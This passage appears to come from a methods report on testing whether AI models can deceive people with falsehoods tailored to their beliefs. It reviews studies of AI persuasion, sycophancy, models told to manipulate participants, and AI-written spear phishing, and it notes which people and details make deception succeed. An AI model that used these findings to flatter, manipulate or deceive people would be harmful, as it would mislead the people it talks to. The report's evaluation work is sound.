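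The for-and-against experiments also had no group that talked about something else. The researchers assumed that such conversations would hardly change belief, as in earlier studies. The gap of 25.7 points between the two groups in the first experiment doesn't depend on this assumption, because the researchers assigned people at random, but the estimate of how much each case contributed to the gap does. If just thinking about the theory for a few minutes had raised everyone's belief by two points, the case for it would really have added 11.6 points and the case against would have removed 14.1.

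The researchers found differences that could help a deceiver choose targets. People who trusted AI more were easier to persuade in either direction, while frequent users of AI were harder to persuade. Politics, religion and age did not reliably predict how far people moved. The effect also varied by theory. The gap between hearing the case for a theory and hearing the case against it was 38.7 points for the 9/11 "inside job" and 18.3 for a cover-up at Area 51, the American air base associated with stories about aliens.

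### Chatbots that simply agree

A chatbot may also strengthen a suspicion without being told to persuade, because many models tend to agree with their users and flatter them, which researchers call sycophancy. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Those whose chatbot took their side felt more in the right afterwards than those whose chatbot didn't, by about one point on a seven-point scale, and were less willing to make amends. Both groups used a chatbot, so the study doesn't show how either would have felt without one.

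In *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, Steve Rathje and colleagues report three experiments on political topics with 3,285 people, including some who only chatted about pets, for comparison. Chatbots instructed to validate people's views made those people more extreme and more certain, and people saw these chatbots as unbiased. *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* (Hedrih, 2026) describes how the third experiment separated validation from facts. One-sided facts accounted for most of the change in attitudes, while validation made the conversation more enjoyable.

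Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, show how facts that fit what someone already believes can mislead them even if they reason well. They asked 557 people to work out the rule behind the numbers 2, 4, 6, which was that all three must be even. Suppose a participant guesses that the numbers must rise by two, and the chatbot offers 8, 10, 12 as another example. If she thinks the chatbot chose at random from everything the rule allows, she will reasonably take this as good evidence for her guess, since few sets of even numbers rise by two. But if the chatbot chose the example to match her guess, she would have seen it under either rule, so she has learned nothing about which rule is right. With an ordinary GPT-5.1 chatbot, people's confidence rose by 5.4 points and only 5.9% found the rule. When the examples were random, confidence fell sharply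 and 29.5% found it.

The strongest evidence against a general danger comes from Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*. They gave 1,500 people decisions on topics such as investments, public policy and sharing money, and asked which way they were leaning. Some then talked to an ordinary chatbot. It favoured arguments for the person's leaning, yet people with opposite leanings ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than those who had no conversation. Telling the chatbot to be more agreeable weakened this effect but did not push people further apart. Conlon and Schwardmann also note that Rathje and colleagues found no effect on attitudes from chatbots without special instructions.

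Their explanation is that people learn something from the chatbot's information and allow for its tendency to agree. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) gives this some support. In its simulations, users who knew the chatbot might be sycophantic were much less likely to become convinced of something false, though some still did. A smaller experiment by Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, is also evidence against a large effect. Among 200 people discussing policy, those using an agreeable chatbot changed their opinions about as often as those using one that put accuracy first.

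These experiments suggest that a chatbot usually influences people much less through ordinary agreeableness than when it is instructed to persuade them. But the experiments used decisions and policy questions, which are not like a private suspicion, and most of the conversations were short. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) examines more than 390,000 messages from the chat logs of 19 people with delusional beliefs, and finds a pattern consistent with users and chatbots reinforcing each other's false beliefs over time. These were extreme cases, and we can't tell from the logs what would have happened to these people without a chatbot.

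## Recording what targets believe and deciding what the model may know

The conspiracy experiments couldn't show how much a chatbot gains from knowing a person's reasons. To measure this, an evaluator must record people's beliefs before the test and decide how much of the record each version of the model may see. A rater must also judge how well each falsehood fits its target's recorded beliefs, without knowing whether the target believed the falsehood.

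### The suspicion and the specific claim

Suppose the test uses an invented claim that managers at a bus company deleted a report on faulty brakes. Before anyone meets the model, the evaluator asks each participant:

1. How likely is it, from 0 to 100%, that this company hides safety problems?
2. How confident are you in that answer?
3. What makes you think so?
4. How likely is it, from 0 to 100%, that its managers deleted a report on faulty brakes last year?

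Question 1 measures background suspicion, and question 4 measures belief in the falsehood. Hardly anyone has a view on an event that somebody has just made up, so answers to question 4 will mostly be low, even among people who deeply distrust the company.

With both answers, the evaluator can work out why a falsehood succeeded. Suppose Rosa thinks it 60% likely that the company hides safety problems, and Karl thinks it 20% likely. Both think that if it does, there is a 10% chance that it deleted such a report. Their priors for the claim are then 6% and 2%. If both give a forged email a likelihood ratio of 16, Rosa ends at about 51% and Karl at about 25%, and the gap comes entirely from her greater initial suspicion. If Rosa ended at 70%, she would have used a ratio of about 37, which would suggest that she was also less critical of the email because it fit her suspicion.

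This calculation needs probabilities, which many persuasion experiments don't collect. Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, asked people how much they agreed with a proposition, from 0 to 100. That suits opinions such as "Social media are making people stupid", but an agreement rating of 60 doesn't mean a 60% chance. If someone answers 0, no evidence can raise their odds in the calculation, so the form should accept answers such as "one in a thousand". Deleting the report (question 4) would be one way of hiding a safety problem (question 1), so anyone who gives question 4 the higher probability has probably misunderstood the scale.

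The confidence rating separates people who say 50% after weighing the evidence from people who say it because they have no idea. The open question shows why someone is suspicious. One passenger may distrust the company because a driver told her about worn tyres, and another because it once sued a local newspaper. A forged maintenance log would fit the first passenger's beliefs better, and a forged letter from the company's lawyers would fit the second's. Moore and colleagues took a more structured approach by having 76 people rate the main proposition and a set of related beliefs before and after the conversation.

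### When to ask

Asking just before the conversation is simplest, because nobody drops out and the answers are current. But the question brings the suspicion to mind just before the model appeals to it, and it may tell participants what the test is about. They may also remember the number they gave and stick to it. Asking a week earlier reduces these problems, but some participants will drop out and others may change their minds in the meantime.

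The evaluator can also hide the important question among others. In *Sensed but Not Told*, participants rated 20 statements about AI ethics, education, the cost of living and social media before a chatbot argued with them about some of them. However, participants picked four statements on which they had a clear position, so they knew which ones mattered. In a test of fabrications, the evaluator should choose the statements without telling participants which ones.

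Another risk of Question 4 is that it introduces people to the falsehood, so the claim may seem more familiar when the model makes it. In the headline experiments, people were more likely to say "true" when a claim was familiar.

In 2021 the political scientists Scott Clifford, Geoffrey Sheagley and Spencer Piston compared survey experiments that measured opinions beforehand with ones that measured them only afterwards. Across six studies the designs tended to give the same results, and measuring beforehand made the estimates more precise. But political opinions are different from an invented event that people first hear of in a questionnaire, so an evaluator should still check whether asking about the event beforehand changes the results.

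A design that the psychologist Richard Solomon proposed in 1949 does this. The evaluator puts question 4 to a random half of the participants beforehand, and within each half assigns some people to the persuader and others to an unrelated conversation. Everyone answers it at the end. The averages might be:

| | After the persuader | After an unrelated conversation | Effect of the persuader |
|---|---|---|---|
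| Asked beforehand | 31% | 12% | 19 points |
| Not asked beforehand | 24% | 10% | 14 points |

Here the early question raised belief by 2 points on its own and made the persuader look 5 points more effective. Moore and colleagues had a control group who rated one proposition but discussed another, such as whether dogs are better than cats. Such a group can be used to measure the effect of asking twice, but not whether the early question changes how persuadable people are, because everyone answered it.

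The evaluator can't leave out question 1 in the same way, because without it nobody knows which falsehoods fit which people. The evaluator can instead randomize its timing, so that some people answer it a week earlier and others just before the conversation. Asking it both times also helps when studying the most suspicious participants. People who give an unusually high rating once will on average give a slightly lower one next time, even if nobody has talked to them, and averaging the two ratings reduces this effect.

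### What the model may know

How much of this record the model should see depends on the attacker or product that the evaluator is worried about.

| What the model has | Who might have the same |
|---|---|
| Nothing | A spammer with a list of addresses |
| Demographic facts | An advertiser or political campaign that buys data |
| The person's rating of the suspicion | A pressure group whose survey the person answered |
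| The person's reasons, in their own words | Someone who reads the person's public posts |
| Past messages | A chatbot with a memory, or an intruder in a mailbox |
| Signals the person never chose to disclose | The maker of a headset or smartwatch |

The evaluator can also let the model ask questions under any of these conditions. A model that starts out knowing nothing about the person but can chat for ten minutes resembles a phone scammer who questions victims before choosing a story. If it does as well as a model that received the person's reasons in advance, withholding personal data offers little protection.

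Real attackers also get some facts about their targets wrong, whereas participants who describe themselves to a researcher are mostly accurate. In *Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (2026), an automated tool produced accurate profiles of its targets in 88% of cases. An evaluator who gives the model perfect information will therefore overstate what an outsider could do, but not what a company with its own chat logs could do.

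*Sensed but Not Told* is a small study in which 24 participants wore a virtual-reality headset while GPT-4 Turbo argued against their opinions. In some conversations, the researchers secretly passed the model the person's heart rate and pupil size. Before participants learned of this, they rated the chatbot 3.75 out of 7 for persuasiveness when it had the signals and 2.33 when it didn't. Over the whole study, they moved towards the chatbot's position in 53% of conversations with signals and 26% without.

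But in those conversations, the researchers also told the model to infer the person's state and adapt its tone, and they removed this instruction along with the signals. In a preliminary study, judges had seen emotional adaptation in 15% of the replies when the model had only the instruction, 3% when it had only the data, and nearly 100% when it had both. The model clearly used the signals, but the main study can't show whether reading a person correctly made it more persuasive or whether adapting to anyone's heart rate would have worked as well. Heart rate also doesn't reveal what a person suspects. At most, it could help a model notice that the person had reacted to something it said.

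### How phishing tests rate fit

Companies have rated the fit of deceptive messages for years, because many train their staff by sending them harmless phishing emails. A phishing email imitates a message from a legitimate sender to get the recipient to click a link or hand over information. When many staff click, managers want to know whether the staff were careless or the email was hard to spot. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) developed the Phish Scale to help them tell.

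Dawkins and Jacobs (2023), in *NIST Phish Scale User Guide*, describe two separate ratings. One is a count of features that might give the email away, such as spelling mistakes. The other, premise alignment, measures how well the email's story matches the recipients' work. Someone who knows that work gives the email 0, 2, 4, 6 or 8 points on each of five elements:

- it imitates a workplace process;
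- it is relevant to the recipients' jobs;
- it matches current events, inside or outside the workplace;
- it makes people worry about what will happen if they don't click;
- the recipients have had training or warnings about such emails.

The rater adds the first four scores and subtracts the fifth. A total of 10 or less is weak alignment, 11 to 17 is medium, and 18 or more is strong. An email to a finance department about a missed payment might score 6 + 8 + 2 + 4 − 4 = 16, which is medium. If that email also has eight or fewer giveaways, the guide rates it very difficult to detect.

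If the sender also threatened legal action by the end of the day, the worry score might rise from 4 to 8 and the total to 20. The email would count as strongly aligned, although its story fits the recipients' work no better than before. A manager who wants to predict clicks may not mind, but an evaluator studying fit should use only the first three elements and score pressure separately.

### What the validation studies found

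*A Phish Scale* (Steves, Greene and Theofanos, 2019) applied the original version of the scale to seven exercises at NIST. The three emails with high alignment had click rates of 20.5% to 49.3%, compared with 8.7% to 11.6% for the other four. Five of the emails, including all three with high alignment, went to the same unit of about 70 people, so differences between departments don't explain the result.

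A bigger problem is that the researchers rated the emails after the exercises and used the click rates to decide how many giveaways counted as few, some or many. The CIA's analysts had the same problem when they sorted military deceptions whose outcomes they already knew. The email researchers also counted threats as alignment. They wrote that one of the three successful emails was more aligned because it warned staff of possible disciplinary action over the websites they had visited.

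Rozema and Davis (2025), in *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work*, ran a much larger test at an American financial technology firm. Each of 12,511 employees received one simulated email, which the firm's security staff had classified using the scale. Employees clicked on 7.0% of the easy emails, 8.7% of the medium ones and 15.0% of the hard ones. Rozema and Davis call this the first large-scale validation of the scale.

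Their published ratings don't show that fit was responsible. The hard emails fitted the recipients' work slightly less well than the easy ones, averaging about 2.1 for alignment on a three-point scale, compared with about 2.4. Both groups averaged about 15 giveaways. Two of the hard emails had the lowest possible alignment score, with a note that the scenario was vague and unrelated to anyone's role. The difficulty labels did predict clicks, but something other than the two ratings must have separated hard emails from easy ones. The emails came from a training company that had already assigned its own difficulty levels. If those levels reflected earlier click rates, they would predict later ones regardless of why people clicked.

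Raters also find alignment hard to judge. *How to Scale a Phish* (Dawkins and Jacobs, 2023) reports that when NIST tried the scale with five organisations, 40% of participants found items on premise alignment difficult or very difficult to apply. One said the first three elements were hard to tell apart.

An evaluator of AI models can avoid most of these problems. Two raters see the target's suspicion and reasons next to the falsehood, but not the target's later ratings or which version of the model wrote it. If the falsehood came up in conversation, they should see only the model's side, because a reply such as "I knew it!" would give the result away. The evaluator then checks how far the raters agree, using Cohen's kappa:

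κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

If the raters agree on 85% of messages and would agree on 50% by guessing, kappa is 0.35 / 0.5 = 0.7. A low value would mean that they had no shared idea of what counts as fit.

### What trials of AI-written phishing measured

In several trials, researchers have had language models write phishing emails for particular people. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024) reports an early trial with 101 participants. The click rate was 12% for control emails, 54% for emails by human experts, 54% for emails by the AI alone and 56% for emails by the AI with human help. About 40% of people in the two AI groups said personalization had increased their trust in the email. The gap between 12% and 54% doesn't isolate the effect of tailoring, because it includes the effect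 of any other difference between the emails, such as how well they were written.

Czybik, Kouam and colleagues tested about 7,700 people with emails based on information found online. They report in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* that personalization almost tripled the click rate compared with generic phishing. BIFOLD, one of the institutes involved, gives a factor of 2.4 in *AI Goes Phishing*. Both figures are far larger than any in the experiments on political opinions, where personalization added about 5% to the effect.

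The difference makes sense because a phishing email has to give the recipient a reason to think this sender would write to them, and a correct detail about their work supplies one. An argument for a tram line can be convincing whoever sends it. Clicking also takes much less belief than changing an opinion. In one of the NIST exercises, 439 people clicked, but only 107 of them went on to enter data on the page that opened.

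In *Engineered Persuasion*, Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026) varied how much information the model had. They asked 180 American workers for details about their jobs, and GPT-4o used these to write eight emails for each person. Participants knew the emails were simulated phishing. They rated how convincing each one was and said what they would do with it.

| What GPT-4o knew | Convincing (0–100) | Would open the link |
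|---|---|---|
| Workplace | 56.6 | 31.9% |
| Also name and job title | 59.5 | 36.4% |
| Also responsibilities | 60.7 | 36.3% |
| Also a coworker and a shared project | 64.3 | 43.0% |

Only the last level clearly raised the share of participants who said they would open the link. Participants were on their guard when they answered the survey, so the differences between levels are more informative than the percentages themselves. More detail can also backfire. Of the participants' comments on personal details, 67% described something that made an email more convincing and 33% described something that made it less convincing. For example, one participant received an email about lesson plans but didn't write any.

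Francia and colleagues noticed afterwards that emails from a named person who mentioned the coworker did best, with 47.3% of participants willing to open the link. All 300 of these emails came from the last level, so the researchers could not separate the effect of mentioning the coworker from the effect of the other information the model had at that level, and they report the pattern only as a description. An evaluator who wants to know whether a particular detail matters has to vary it deliberately.

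*Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) took its information about targets from public social media posts. Participants found the more personalized of 35 AI-written emails less suspicious, with a correlation of −0.49. But the same participants rated both personalization and suspicion, and someone taken in by an email may well think it more personal. Using independent raters would have avoided this problem.

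All these trials measured fit with a person's circumstances, such as their employer or current project, and none recorded what the person suspected. They show that a deceiver can gain a good deal from knowing someone's situation, but not how much more he would gain from knowing their beliefs.

### When a profile contains too little

A test can also fail because it gives the model no useful information about its targets. Suppose four suspicions about the bus company are equally common, and a falsehood moves people 12 points if it fits their suspicion and 6 points if it doesn't. Without any information about its targets, a model picks the right suspicion 25% of the time and moves people 7.5 points on average. Given each person's age and job, it might pick correctly 40% of the time and move them 8.4 points. Given each person's stated suspicion, it might pick correctly 95% of the time and move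 them 11.7 points.

The tailoring gain is then 0.9 points with the thin profile and 4.2 with the full one, although fit matters equally in both. An evaluator who tested only the thin profile could easily conclude that tailoring doesn't work.

To guard against this, the evaluator can show the profiles to people who haven't seen the questionnaire and ask them to guess what each target suspects. If their guesses are no better than chance, the profiles probably contain too little information to test tailoring to beliefs. The evaluator should also check that the model used the profiles, by giving raters a message and four profiles and asking which person the message was written for. If raters pick the right profile only a quarter of the time, the "tailored" messages are generic.

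## Choosing the outcome: belief, change of belief or action

Once people have seen a falsehood, an evaluator can score its success in several ways, and who counts as most deceived can depend on the score. Suppose three passengers receive the same forged email, which suggests that the bus company hides safety problems. All three think such an email is four times as likely to appear if the accusation is true as if it is false. They differ only in how strongly they suspected the company beforehand. Each will stop using the buses if they come to think the accusation is at least 70% likely.

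| Passenger | Belief before | Belief after | Points gained | Crosses 70%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nadia | 5% | 17% | 12 | No |
| Owen | 40% | 73% | 33 | Yes |
| Paula | 90% | 97% | 7 | No, already above it |

Paula, Owen and Nadia all gave the email exactly the same weight, but its apparent effect on them depends on the measure. The order is Paula, Owen, Nadia by final belief and Owen, Nadia, Paula by points gained. Judged by the 70% threshold, the email made a difference only to Owen. Measuring final belief credits the email with a conviction Paula already had, while measuring points gained makes it look more effective with Nadia, who is trusting, than with Paula.

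For a likelihood ratio of L, a person gains the most points if her prior is 1/(1 + √L). With a ratio of 4, that prior is one third, and the email would raise it to two thirds. People cross the threshold if they start between about 37% and 70%, so both scores favour people in the middle, but slightly different ones.

This doesn't bias a comparison between two messages if the evaluator assigns them at random. Both groups then start with similar beliefs, so the difference between them is about the same whether the evaluator compares final beliefs or gains. But the size of that difference depends on who takes part. If tailoring raised the likelihood ratio from 4 to 6, it would add about 7 points to Nadia's final belief and to Owen's, but less than 1 point to Paula's. If most participants were already convinced, the test would show almost no effect from tailoring.

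Starting beliefs are a bigger problem when an evaluator compares people whose views a message fits with people whose views it contradicts, because by definition these groups begin with different beliefs.

### Deceptive arguments against the reader's own view

Yeo, Jin and colleagues (2026) made that comparison in *Can LLMs Persuade Humans with Deception?* and found that deceptive arguments were more persuasive when they opposed the reader's view. This looks like the reverse of Magruder's principle that it is easier to strengthen a belief than to change it.

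In the study, 602 people rated their agreement with ten claims, such as that self-driving cars should replace human drivers, on a scale from 1 to 7. After each rating, the participant read an argument of 250 to 300 words by Claude Sonnet 4 and rated the claim again, which gave 6,020 judgements. Five of the ten arguments supported the participant's side and five opposed it. Eight groups each read arguments built on a single deceptive strategy, a ninth read arguments that combined three strategies, and a control group read arguments that used only true facts.

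The researchers scored each judgement with a success index:

index = S × D × (rating after − rating before).

S is +1 if the participant initially agreed with the claim and −1 if she disagreed. D is +1 if the argument supported her view and −1 if it opposed it. A positive index means her rating moved in the direction the argument favored. Someone who starts at 6, reads an opposing argument and drops to 4 scores 1 × (−1) × (−2) = 2. Participants who started at 4 neither agreed nor disagreed, so the researchers assigned their sign afterwards, based on the argument's stance.

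Any score above zero counted as a success. Success rates differed clearly for four strategies:

| Strategy | Argument took the reader's side | Argument opposed the reader |
|---|---|---|
| Inventing facts or selecting them misleadingly | 35.2% | 69.7% |
| Exploiting uncertainty, so that doubters must disprove the claim | 28.2% | 57.3% |
| Misusing authority, for example with made-up expert support | 27.0% | 39.7% |
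| Diverting attention from the real issue | 27.3% | 39.0% |

The scale could explain some of this. A person who starts at 6 can rise by one point but fall by five, and if she starts at 7, an argument on her side cannot succeed. But this limit is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Invented facts succeeded half as often when they took the reader's side, so for the limit to explain the gap alone, about half the ratings would have to have started at 1 or 7. That is hard to believe, because the researchers chose topics on which many people in an earlier dataset were neutral.

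But people near one end of a scale also have less room to move further toward it. Suppose a reader is 80% sure of something. An argument in favour with a likelihood ratio of 4 raises her confidence by 14 points, to 94%, while an equally strong argument against lowers it by 30 points, to 50%. She moves about twice as far for the opposing argument even though she gives both the same weight. Ratings of agreement probably compress in a similar way near the ends of their scale, although they aren't probabilities.

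Regression to the mean works in the same direction. Suppose people who first answer 6 would answer 5.7 on average if asked again without reading anything. The index would count that drift as success for opposing arguments and failure for agreeing ones, creating a gap of 0.6 points between the two without any persuasion. The real drift was probably smaller, because participants gave their second rating soon after the first and could remember it. But nobody can subtract it, because every group read an argument.

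The control group helps with part of the problem, because its members used the same scale and would have drifted in the same way. Among readers whose view the argument opposed, inventing facts and exploiting uncertainty both changed opinions significantly more than true facts did. The researchers assigned people to these groups at random, so neither room on the scale nor regression to the mean explains that difference. This is good evidence that some kinds of deception change opponents' minds more than honest argument does, but it doesn't show that opponents are easier to deceive than sympathisers, because sympathisers' ratings have less room to move in response to a stronger argument.

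The choice of mild topics can't explain the gap by itself, because both kinds of argument covered the same topics, but it probably made the gap larger. Someone who leans slightly against lab-grown meat may change sides after reading 300 words, but Tom, who has trusted his boss for ten years, probably won't lose that trust so easily. Yeo and colleagues avoided polarized issues because opinions on them hardly move, and they warn that their results may not extend to such issues.

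The index also doesn't measure what people believe at the end. It counts a reader who moves from 2 to 3 as a success, although she still disagrees, and one who stays at 6 as a failure, although she agrees. The experiment doesn't contradict the headline studies, in which people more often accepted falsehoods that suited their side, because those studies measured final belief and this one measured change. The two measures can give opposite results, as they do for Paula and Owen.

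In separate interviews, ten people thought aloud while reading some of the arguments. One thought a statistic was absurdly high but found the overall story plausible. Another, who opposed a ban on selling petrol cars, moved to neutral despite being unsure whether the invented figures were real. Ten interviews are too few to show how common this is, but they give evaluators a reason to ask about both the specific falsehood and the broader suspicion after the test. For example, a passenger might doubt that managers deleted a report on brakes but still trust the company less than before.

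### Separate scores for strengthening and flipping

In a Google DeepMind study, Akbulut and colleagues kept these two kinds of change separate. They tested Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in the United Kingdom, the United States and India. Participants gave their opinion of a public policy, divided an imaginary sum between a safe and a risky investment fund, or chose between two invented food supplements. About a third then talked to a model with a hidden goal and instructions to use manipulative tactics. Another third talked to a model with the same kind of goal but instructions not to deceive or invent misinformation. The rest read cards with one-sided arguments.

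Each participant could succeed on only one of two belief scores, depending on which side the model or the cards argued for. If it was the side she already leaned toward, the researchers checked whether her belief had strengthened by at least half of the remaining distance to that end of the 0–100 scale. Someone who started at 60 had to reach 80. If it was the opposite side, the researchers checked whether her belief had flipped to the other side of 50.

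If the ratings were probabilities, Bayes' rule would give the strength of evidence needed to meet each score. A person who starts at p would need a likelihood ratio of 1 + 1/p to count as strengthened. That is 3 at 50% and about 2.1 at 90%, so everyone would need roughly the same strength of evidence. To count as flipped, she would need a ratio of (1 − p)/p, which is 1.5 at 40% but 19 at 5%. The flipping score therefore depends heavily on how many participants start just below the middle. Of the three passengers, Owen would count as flipped and Paula as strengthened, although she gained only 7 points. Nadia would count as neither, even though she gained more than Paula.

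People who started at exactly 50 went into the strengthening group, although they had no leaning to strengthen, and had to move 25 points to count as affected. Someone who went from 50 to 70 therefore counted as unaffected despite having formed a clear opinion, while someone at 49 could flip by moving two points. People at or near 50 are unsure, so it would be better to give them a separate category, especially in a test of falsehoods that play on suspicions.

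The researchers also measured two kinds of action in each area. In the policy task, participants could sign a petition and give up part of a $3 bonus (or a similar sum in local currency) to a campaign group. In the other two tasks they could ask to see an adviser, and then stake a small bonus on their investment plan or spend part of one on a trial of their supplement. The campaign groups, funds and supplements were fictitious, as participants learned afterwards. The researchers' counts give these success rates:

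| Outcome | Model told to manipulate | Model given only the goal | Cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: strengthened | 56% | 55% | 47% |
| Policy: flipped | 49% | 46% | 31% |
| Policy: signed petition | 40% | 39% | 34% |
| Policy: donated | 15% | 15% | 12% |
| Finance: strengthened | 49% | 42% | 17% |
| Finance: flipped | 65% | 62% | 35% |
| Finance: asked for adviser | 20% | 19% | 17% |
| Finance: staked bonus | 62% | 60% | 52% |
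| Health: strengthened | 59% | 50% | 58% |
| Health: flipped | 55% | 41% | 46% |
| Health: asked for adviser | 21% | 21% | 20% |
| Health: paid for trial | 11% | 10% | 10% |

The model was most effective in finance and least effective in health, where the version without manipulative instructions strengthened fewer people's preferences than the cards did. Part of the difference comes from the cards, which were much more persuasive about supplements than about funds. The paper's results are odds ratios, which can make effects sound larger than they are. The odds ratio for strengthening in finance is 4.76, but the share of people whose preferences strengthened was about three times as high with the model as with the cards.

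Effects on beliefs and actions often differed. In finance, the model greatly increased the share of people who changed their plans but had no clear effect on how many asked for an adviser. In policy, it increased signatures, but the rise in donations could be due to chance. Indian participants were more likely than British or American ones to make both kinds of commitment on policy and health, even though fewer of them strengthened their beliefs.

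The action scores also have weaknesses. In the finance task, people staked the bonus on whatever plan they chose, so someone who ignored the model's advice could apparently count as a success. This score may reflect confidence in the plan more than obedience to the model.

Counting how often a model uses manipulative tactics is a poor substitute for these measurements. Akbulut and colleagues used another language model to look for eight such tactics, including appeals to fear and guilt, in the policy conversations. At least one appeared in 30.3% of replies when the tested model was told to manipulate and in 8.8% when it was given only the goal. Yet the two versions had nearly the same success on all four policy outcomes. Across the three areas, they differed clearly on only three of the twelve outcomes. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes a similar result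 from an earlier test with 610 people. Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative tactics more often than its predecessor, but Google found no evidence that it was better at changing beliefs or behaviour.

Appeals to fear and guilt were more common in conversations that left beliefs unchanged, while blaming an out-group and casting doubt on institutions were more common in those that changed them. None of these tactics was linked to action. These are only correlations, and a model may appeal to fear because the participant is already resisting. Inventing evidence was not among the eight tactics.

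No group in the study received messages tailored to participants' recorded beliefs. The separate scores show how the model did when its goal happened to match a person's leaning and when it didn't, but they follow no consistent pattern. Compared with the cards, the model told to manipulate did better at flipping than at strengthening in policy and health, but the reverse was true in finance. Even a consistent pattern would have been hard to interpret, because the two scores have different thresholds. King writes that Google DeepMind is now exploring how to test manipulation ethically in conversations about deeply held personal beliefs.

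### When the people who act are not the people who change their minds

*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) measured whether people signed real petitions. In two experiments with 14,779 British adults, models tried to persuade people to support causes such as protecting trees or opposing facial recognition. To sign, participants had to enter their name and email address on a separate website. In the first experiment, the share who signed was 12.8 percentage points higher than among people who had chatted about a neutral topic. In the second, it was 19.7 points higher.

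The versions of the persuader that changed attitudes most did not collect the most signatures. In the first experiment, telling a model to give information about the issue nearly tripled its effect on support for the petition, from 0.07 to 0.20 standard deviations. But it raised signing by about 12 points, compared with 13 for other instructions. In the second experiment, the same approach produced the fewest signatures of the eight strategies tested.

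Across all versions, the correlation between effects on attitudes and effects on signing was 0.05 in the first experiment and 0.18 in the second. These figures are weak evidence by themselves. The second comes from only eight strategies, so the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.8. The results for the information strategy are stronger evidence because they come from large, randomly assigned groups.

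The most important result for a test of fit is that attitudes changed mainly among people who did not already support the petition, while the increase in signing came mainly from people who did. An evaluator who measured only attitudes would conclude, like Yeo and colleagues, that the model works best on people who disagree with it, but counting signatures from the same conversations would lead to the opposite conclusion. This analysis was exploratory, but the researchers checked that the split wasn't due to supporters having no room left to move up the attitude scale.

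Many supporters may have been, like Owen, just short of the conviction they needed to act, or they may have been convinced already and needed only encouragement. Everyone got the chance to sign at the end, but only the persuader had spent several minutes urging people to do so. If encouragement was enough, a forger who wants people to act on something they already suspect might not need very good evidence. An evaluator could test this by adding a group whose chatbot asks them to sign without giving any reasons.

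Persuasion sometimes changes both belief and action. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), AI beat professional canvassers both at changing attitudes and at raising real donations. But the researchers told the model to use a strategy designed for donations when it asked for money, so this doesn't show that the messages that change attitudes also raise donations. In the conspiracy experiments, belief in a theory rose much more than willingness to post in support of it.

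### Which outcomes to report together

An evaluator of tailored falsehoods should report four outcomes: the change in belief in percentage points, the likelihood ratio it implies, the share of people who cross a threshold, and one real action people take. All four have faults, but each makes up for a fault in another.

Measuring change in points is easy to understand and allows comparison with earlier experiments, but it favours people who start in the middle. Reporting results separately for people who began at, say, below 10%, 10–25%, 25–50%, 50–75% and above 75% reduces this problem, though it makes each group smaller and its average less certain. Each report should cover both the specific falsehood and the background suspicion, since a message can change one without the other.

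The implied likelihood ratio removes most of the effect of a person's starting belief, but it is very sensitive near 0% and 100%. A move from 1% to 2% counts as much as one from 50% to 67%, so a few careless answers near the extremes could dominate the average. The evaluator should therefore report the median as well, and decide beforehand how to treat answers of 0% and 100%.

A deceiver usually wants to cause a decision, and counting the people who cross a threshold of belief comes closer to measuring that. But any fixed threshold is arbitrary. If it is set at 70%, someone who goes from 69% to 71% crosses it, while someone who goes from 5% to 65% does not. To address this, the evaluator can ask participants beforehand how sure they would need to be to stop using the buses, or show the share of people above every level of belief before and after the persuasion attempt. The evaluator should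 also count people who cross in the other direction. If 8% rise above the threshold and 5% fall below it, the net effect is 3 percentage points.

Action is the outcome closest to real harm, but researchers can ethically test only inexpensive, harmless choices. For instance, participants might give up 20 cents of a bonus to pay for an independent check of the buses, and get the money back when they learn that the accusation was invented. Such small choices are weak evidence of whether someone would leave a job or empty a savings account. Some people will also pay because they like safety checks or were already suspicious. Researchers should therefore give every group an identically worded request and again report the results separately for each range of starting belief.

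Four outcomes in five ranges of belief make 20 comparisons. Even if tailoring had no effect, we would expect about one of them to look statistically significant by chance at the usual 5% level. The evaluator should therefore name one main outcome before the test begins. The best choice is probably the change in belief, in points, among people who start between 10% and 75%. These people already have some suspicion that a falsehood can fit, and their belief has enough room to rise for an effect to show. Measuring belief also takes fewer participants than measuring action to give a clear answer. If tailoring raises their belief but not their readiness to pay 20 cents, there is reason to doubt how much the change in belief matters. Tailoring could also raise payments without changing belief, in which case the model may have learned whom to encourage and how, and a test of belief alone would miss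 this.

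## Comparison groups, invented claims and sample size

To find out whether tailoring raises belief in a falsehood, an evaluator needs groups of participants, or arms, that differ in one respect at a time. A test of tailored falsehoods needs four. Chance decides who goes into which, and everyone answers the same questions before and after. Suppose average belief in the falsehood rises by these amounts:

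| Arm | What participants meet | Rise in belief |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | An article on an unrelated subject | 1 point |
| Generic | A persuader that knows nothing about them in advance | 9 points |
| Tailored | A persuader that has their recorded beliefs | 11 points |
| Mismatched | A persuader that has somebody else's recorded beliefs | 7 points |

The generic persuader's effect is 9 − 1 = 8 points. Tailoring adds 11 − 9 = 2 points, and wrong information reduces the effect by 9 − 7 = 2 points. The difference between the tailored and mismatched arms combines both, so it is 4 points. A deceiver who would otherwise send everyone the same message gains only the 2 points from tailoring.

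The no-AI arm could read a one-sided text instead of an unrelated one. The comparison would show what the AI adds beyond a written case, but would also depend on the text's quality. In the Google DeepMind study, Akbulut and colleagues presented their cards as focus-group reviews in the health task and as analysts' opinions in the finance task. They suspect people found the reviews more appealing, which could explain why the cards did so well in the health task.

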